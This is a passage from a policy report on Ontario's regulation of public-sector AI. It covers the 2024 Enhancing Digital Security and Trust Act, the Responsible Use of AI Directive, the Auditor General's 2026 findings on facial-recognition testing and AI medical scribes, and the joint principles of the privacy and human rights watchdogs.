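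The same majority rejected a list of prohibited uses, which Riddell called over-restrictive. He had a point about the drafting, because the list included not only social scoring and collecting faces from the internet for facial recognition but also "automated decision making" with no qualification. Read literally, that would have stopped a public body from using AI to approve even a routine application. The House had set a deadline for amendments, so Glover could not have narrowed the wording in committee.

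The government members also voted down a whistleblower clause because Riddell considered existing public service law sufficient. An amendment to put human rights in the preamble never reached a vote. The chair, Lorne Coe, ruled it out of order because no change to the rest of the bill had made a new preamble necessary.

### The 2024 Act as passed

The bill passed its final vote and received royal assent on 25 November 2024, four days after the committee finished, according to myparliament.ca's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024). Cardy (2025) observed in *Ontario’s new public sector cybersecurity and AI law now in force* that the only notable change from the first draft was to exclude the Legislative Assembly from the new rules.

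The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers from the input it receives" how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This partly settles the 2021 question of whether the rules would cover every algorithm. A program that checks an application against fixed criteria probably does not infer anything, so it would fall outside the definition unless a regulation added it. The Act covers systems that a public body builds, buys or has a contractor develop, as well as publicly available ones, so a ministry could not avoid the rules by having staff use a free chatbot.

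The Act applies to "public sector entities", a broad group that includes school boards, children's aid societies, and institutions under the provincial and municipal freedom of information laws. But a body in this group has no duties under the AI sections until a regulation names it and describes the circumstances in which the duties apply. Regulations must also supply most of the content of each duty.

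| Section | What the body must do | What regulations must supply, besides the bodies and circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | Inform the public about its use of AI | What information to give, and when |
| 5(3) | Set up an accountability framework | The framework's form and content |
| 5(4) | Manage risks | The steps to take |
| 5(5) and 5(6) | Follow requirements and avoid prohibited uses | The requirements and prohibitions |
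| 6 | Disclose its use of AI and have a person oversee it | What to disclose and how the person exercises oversight |

Under section 7, the cabinet "may" make these regulations. The section sets no deadline and also allows the cabinet to exempt bodies from giving information to the public. Under section 8, the minister may add technical standards.

A school board that uses a hiring algorithm like Peel's has no obligations to job applicants under these sections until a regulation names school boards and covers hiring. If the cabinet makes such a regulation, the board will have to inform the public and manage the risks. It will have to check whether the algorithm screens out racialised candidates only if the cabinet makes that check one of the required steps. The AI sections do not mention discrimination, human rights or the Code.

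Independent oversight is also missing. McCarthy had told the committee that the legislative framework provided for oversight by the Privacy Commissioner. Kosseim pointed out the same morning that the privacy amendments partly strengthened her role, but the schedule containing the AI rules made "no reference to my office at all". After the bill passed, Kosseim said that the lack of transparency and explicit independent oversight should concern Ontarians (Singh, 2024, *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings*).

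Two further sections limit what happens when a public body breaks the rules. Under section 12, the Act creates no private law duty of care, so a person harmed by a badly managed system could not base a negligence claim on the Act. Under section 13, a failure to comply does not affect the validity of any decision. If a ministry refused someone a benefit with the help of a system it should have disclosed, the failure to disclose would not invalidate the refusal. The Act also contains no fines for breaking the AI rules. Sections 12 and 13 do not appear to block a discrimination claim under the Code, because they concern only duties and failures under the Act.

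### Section 14 and the Code

Under section 14, any other Ontario Act or regulation prevails if it conflicts with the 2024 Act or its regulations. That includes the Code, which would have prevailed anyway because the 2024 Act contains no exception to the Code's primacy.

However, section 14 gives the same priority to all other provincial legislation. If an AI regulation required a public body to disclose a system and a regulation under another statute required it to keep the system secret, the body would have to keep it secret. Any conflicting provincial law would have overridden even the six principles if the legislature had included them.

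Brian Saunderson, a government member, said in the committee's closing debate that all provincial legislation must comply with the Code and that section 14 "specifically states that". The section does not mention the Code, but it does have the effect he described. Saunderson added that Charles Finlay, who runs a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, had told the committee that it did not need to put human rights principles in the statute.

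Glover replied that the Code's protection was fragile, because the same government had overridden Charter rights and the Code in a 2022 bill on education workers. That is a reason to worry about the Code, but it gives little support to his amendments because, as Saunderson had pointed out earlier that day, adding human rights language to this statute would not stop a future legislature from overriding those rights.

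The Commission's proposal for impact assessments is easier to defend because a mandatory assessment would have made the public body look for discrimination before it used the system, while the Code's priority matters only once somebody brings a case. The legislature did not require assessments, but the cabinet still can by regulation, under its power to prescribe steps for managing risk.

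## December 2024 to December 2026: guidance in place, AI regulations awaited

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* (the Directive) has applied since 1 December 2024, six days after the 2024 Act received royal assent. The Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers that sets rules for running the government, issued this second set of AI rules without a vote in the legislature. The Directive binds every ministry and provincial agency.

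### What the Directive requires

The Directive covers AI that a ministry buys, builds or finds online, if staff use it to develop or deliver a policy, program or service, or to make decisions. The ministry has to manage the risks in five steps:

1. Write down the problem and decide whether using AI is justified.
2. Identify the risks.
3. Assess them and give the use a risk level.
4. Apply controls in proportion to that level.
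5. Report, monitor and keep the assessment up to date.

The Directive's published text does not define the risk levels or list the controls, and leaves further direction to internal policies. The public therefore cannot tell from it whether a system that helps decide who gets disability support would count as high risk, or which controls would apply if it did.

Ministries must report their AI uses and the risks every year to the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, which is responsible for the Directive. They must work with that ministry to publish a list of uses. A ministry must also disclose its use of AI, and give the public an accessible way to ask about it, when people deal with the AI directly, as with a chatbot, or when AI is "involved in decision-making" that directly affects someone. The word "involved" is usefully broad, since it should include a system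 that only makes recommendations to an official.

The Directive creates no new way to have a decision reviewed, although in May 2024 the ministry had considered requiring one. A person who loses a benefit can ask how the program uses AI, but can only get the decision changed through whatever appeal already existed.

The Directive's six principles include human oversight and human rights, but its list of requirements mentions neither. One principle calls for "clear ongoing human oversight". Another calls for AI use consistent with the Charter and the Code, and makes an understanding of possible discriminatory outcomes part of deciding whether to use AI at all. Deputy ministers and agency heads must ensure that their staff implement the principles, but an official could still work through the five steps thinking mainly about privacy and security. The Directive notes that existing privacy and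 security assessments continue alongside the new steps, and it mentions no equivalent for human rights.

In exceptional circumstances, a ministry can also ask the Management Board for an exemption. The ministry must make a written business case, which the Directive does not require anyone to publish. Officials must review the Directive at least every two years, so the first review was due around the start of December 2026.

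The Directive does not cover municipalities, municipal police services, hospitals or school boards. The Government of Ontario's web page for public bodies, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, suggests that other organisations use the Directive's principles to write their own policies. Some do, and the Hamilton Police Service Board cites the Directive in its AI policy. Another police board could decide not to have an AI policy.

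### The Auditor General's findings

Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, examined how the government was managing AI between January and November 2025. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, dated 12 May 2026, she concluded that the responsible ministry lacked consistently effective processes for adopting AI or for choosing secure tools.

Her most relevant finding for human rights concerned the Document Verification Service, which will use facial recognition to check people's identities before they use government services online. Users will record a live video of themselves and smile or move their faces to show that they are real. The government expects to use the service later for programs such as social assistance, where a false rejection could delay someone's income.

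The supplier had tested the system on 214 people in 2022 and said in its own report that the group was "too small" and not diverse enough. A 2023 test of whether the system could detect fakes covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged either report and had no plan to test more representative groups or to monitor bias after launch.

A group that made up 5% of the 214-person sample would have about 11 members. If the system wrongly rejected 5% of people in that group, a test on 11 of them would still produce no errors about 57% of the time, so a clean result would be very weak evidence that the system worked for them.

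The audit did not show that the system treats any group worse. The government had not announced a launch date when the auditor listed its main AI systems in September 2025. She described representative testing data as a requirement of the Directive. The published Directive calls for reliable and valid systems but has no specific rule on representative data, so the requirement may come from the internal playbook on how to comply. The ministry accepted her recommendation and said it had since planned a phased launch with more diverse testers and in-person alternatives. The auditor had not verified this.

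She also examined AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and draft the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 suppliers after giving each the same two simulated conversations. The drafts contained serious errors:

- Nine of the 20 systems made things up, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
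- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

These suppliers passed because accuracy counted for 4% of the score and bias controls for 2%, while a supplier's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. No criterion in the scoring stage had its own minimum, so a supplier could have scored zero on security, accuracy and bias and still earned up to 407 of the 530 points, above the pass mark of 371. Supply Ontario asked suppliers to describe their bias controls but not to provide test results, although a scribe that misunderstands some accents could produce worse records for some patients.

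Supply Ontario promised to require bias test results and set minimum scores, but it refused to give security, accuracy and bias more weight. Minimum scores would probably fix most of the problem if they are high enough. Health care providers can also buy AI scribes that Supply Ontario never approved.

About 12,000 government staff visited some 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of them as unsafe. The one approved chatbot accounted for only 6% of staff use of generative AI websites. By August, 1,800 of 55,000 staff had taken the government's voluntary course on responsible AI. Staff presumably used unapproved sites for some work that should have gone through the Directive's five steps. The ministry later reported that it had blocked high-risk sites.

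The auditor also found that the ministry had not identified any uses of AI to prohibit and had not decided who would track approved projects or how. Her office plans a follow-up report after two years. Such an audit can show that officials skipped a step, but for most of these systems, nobody has yet published figures on how they treat different groups.

### The human rights impact assessment

In November 2024, the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) released a tool that could have exposed some of these problems earlier. *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the OHRC to the head of the province's public service, describes the tool as the first and only human rights impact assessment for AI in Canada. Any public or private organisation can use it for systems it builds or buys.

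The assessment is a questionnaire in two parts. In the first, an organisation describes the system's purpose and the people it affects, decides whether the risk to human rights is high, and checks whether the system treats Code-protected groups differently. If it does, the organisation considers whether the law permits the difference and whether the system accommodates people's needs. The second part covers the response: internal procedures, explanations and data quality, consultation, and continued testing.

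Suppose a hospital buys a tool that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The hospital double-books those patients' slots, so they often wait longer when they do turn up. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have disabilities and depend on a shared ride service. The tool flags 60 of these 200 patients (30%) and 80 of the other 800 (10%).

Staff would first record that the tool is meant to fill empty slots, which helps patients on the waiting list, but that flagged patients may lose out. Because the tool affects access to health care, they would treat it as high risk. They would then compare the two rates and find the gap. The tool has no information about disability, but it counts missed appointments, and patients can miss them because the shared rides often run late. Its predictions may be accurate, but the tool could still violate the Code.

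Next, the hospital would ask whether it could accommodate these patients without undue hardship. A phone call the day before and a flexible arrival time would probably cost little, so double-booking the patients would be hard to defend. In the second part, the hospital might decide to call flagged patients instead of double-booking them. It would ask disabled patients whether this worked and compare waiting times again after a few months. The tool might still flag 30% of one group and 10% of the other, but the gap would matter much less if a flag led only to a call.

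To do any of this, the hospital would need to know which patients have disabilities, and many organisations do not hold such data. The tool is also voluntary, and neither the 2024 Act nor the Directive requires anyone to complete it, publish the answers or act on them. Completing it is not a defence to a claim under the Code.

### The 2024 Act still lacks AI regulations

The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 of the 2024 Act into force on 29 January 2025. They include sections 5 to 8, which cover AI but still depend on regulations.

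The first regulations dealt with cyber security and pupils' digital information, not AI. Since 1 July 2026, according to the Government of Ontario, hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies have had to assess their cyber security every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours of confirming them. A second regulation requires school boards to give a plain-language notice when they share a pupil's personal digital information with an outside company's software. Parents may therefore learn that an AI tutoring app receives their child's data, but the regulation does not require the school to tell them that the app uses AI or to check whether it works equally well for all pupils.

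In April 2026, before those regulations took effect, Christopher Parsons of the Privacy Commissioner's office told a cyber security conference that the Act was "no more than an empty shell". He complained that nobody could say how the law would apply to misuse of AI until the regulations existed. Urosevic (2026), in *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*, reported that Parsons also called the law "highly laudable" and timely. His criticism is a fair description of the Act's AI sections.

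Public bodies still have to obey older laws when they use AI. Urosevic noted that the Privacy Commissioner's office had already enforced its position on impact assessments and supplier contracts in a decision about McMaster University's use of biometric exam monitoring.

The government presents the same facts more favourably. *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* describes Ontario as the first province or territory to establish guardrails for public-sector AI. The government's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* presents the Framework as a combination of the 2024 Act, the Directive and an inventory of AI uses. It says that past consultations called for AI that is transparent, accountable and risk-managed, and that the government promises further consultation on "potential requirements for the broader public sector".

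The Government of Ontario has published the inventory as *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*, a dataset of systems already in use that officials update periodically. But the phrase "potential requirements" suggests that the government has not firmly decided to regulate AI in hospitals, schools or municipalities. Its page on the 2024 Act listed no AI regulation in July 2026, and there has been no sign of one since.

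### The joint principles of January 2026

On 21 January 2026 the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Global News reported that they called the guidance "urgent and pressing" because the government was still working on its regulations. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote that the principles filled a gap left by the province's delay. The principles build on the two bodies' 2023 joint statement and match the six that the Commission had wanted in the 2024 Act.

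| Principle | What it asks of an institution |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Test the system against independent standards before and during use, including how it works for Ontario's diverse communities |
| Safe | Monitor for harm, assess each new use, and switch off a system that becomes unsafe |
| Privacy protective | Have legal authority to use personal information, use no more than necessary, and tell people about it |
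| Human rights affirming | Find and correct systemic discrimination, and avoid excessive surveillance of marginalised communities or social movements |
| Transparent | Publish a plain-language account of the system, keep technical records, and be able to explain its results |
| Accountable | Make someone responsible for pausing a faulty system, assess its effects on privacy and human rights, and protect whistleblowers |

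In their letter to the head of the public service, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission said the principles would complement the Directive without adding to anyone's burden. That was diplomatic, because the principles are much more demanding than the Directive. For example, the letter calls for institutions to verify a system's performance independently rather than rely on the supplier's assurances. Supply Ontario's purchase of AI scribes and the face-matching tests on 214 people would both have failed that standard.

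The principles also call for two safeguards on individual decisions that the Directive does not offer. People should at least be able to have a lower-risk automated decision reviewed. When the risk is high and the decision could materially affect their well-being, they should be able to choose a human decision-maker instead.

The watchdogs' advice that institutions avoid "the uniform use of AI systems with diverse groups" is harder to follow. It fits the law on adverse-effect discrimination, but it does not specify whether a ministry should set different score thresholds for different groups, retrain the system, or send some cases to a person. Different thresholds could lead to complaints from people in the other groups. The hospital in the invented example had an easier choice, because changing what happened after a flag helped one group without making anyone else worse off.

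The principles also call for an independent oversight body that can enforce them and order corrections. An institution such as a hospital cannot create its own regulator, so in practice that request is for the legislature.

*AI Governance Reimagined*, a commentary by the law firm Lerners, describes the principles as recommendations, not enforceable requirements. It also warns that they matter in an investigation, because the watchdogs wrote that the principles "will ground our assessment" of how organisations adopt AI. A school board would not break the law merely by ignoring them, but if its hiring tool excluded a Code-protected group, the board would have trouble explaining why it had never tested for this.

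### The AI Industrial Strategy

On 30 November 2026 the government released an AI Industrial Strategy, which is mostly about the economy. One of its targets is for 65% of Ontario businesses to use AI by 2031, according to *Ontario unveils AI strategy, new rules for data centres* (Casaletto, 2026).

The Canadian Shield Institute, an independent policy institute, assessed the strategy in *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026). It found that the strategy's approach to responsible use relies on policy frameworks meant to build public trust. These frameworks cover privacy, cyber security and responsible AI use, and some are still to come. The institute found no commitment to AI-specific legislation and no clear account of how the government would measure trust.

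Since January 2025, the cabinet has been able to make binding AI rules for hospitals, school boards, police and municipalities without a further vote, so the lack of a promised new law matters less for the public sector than it sounds.
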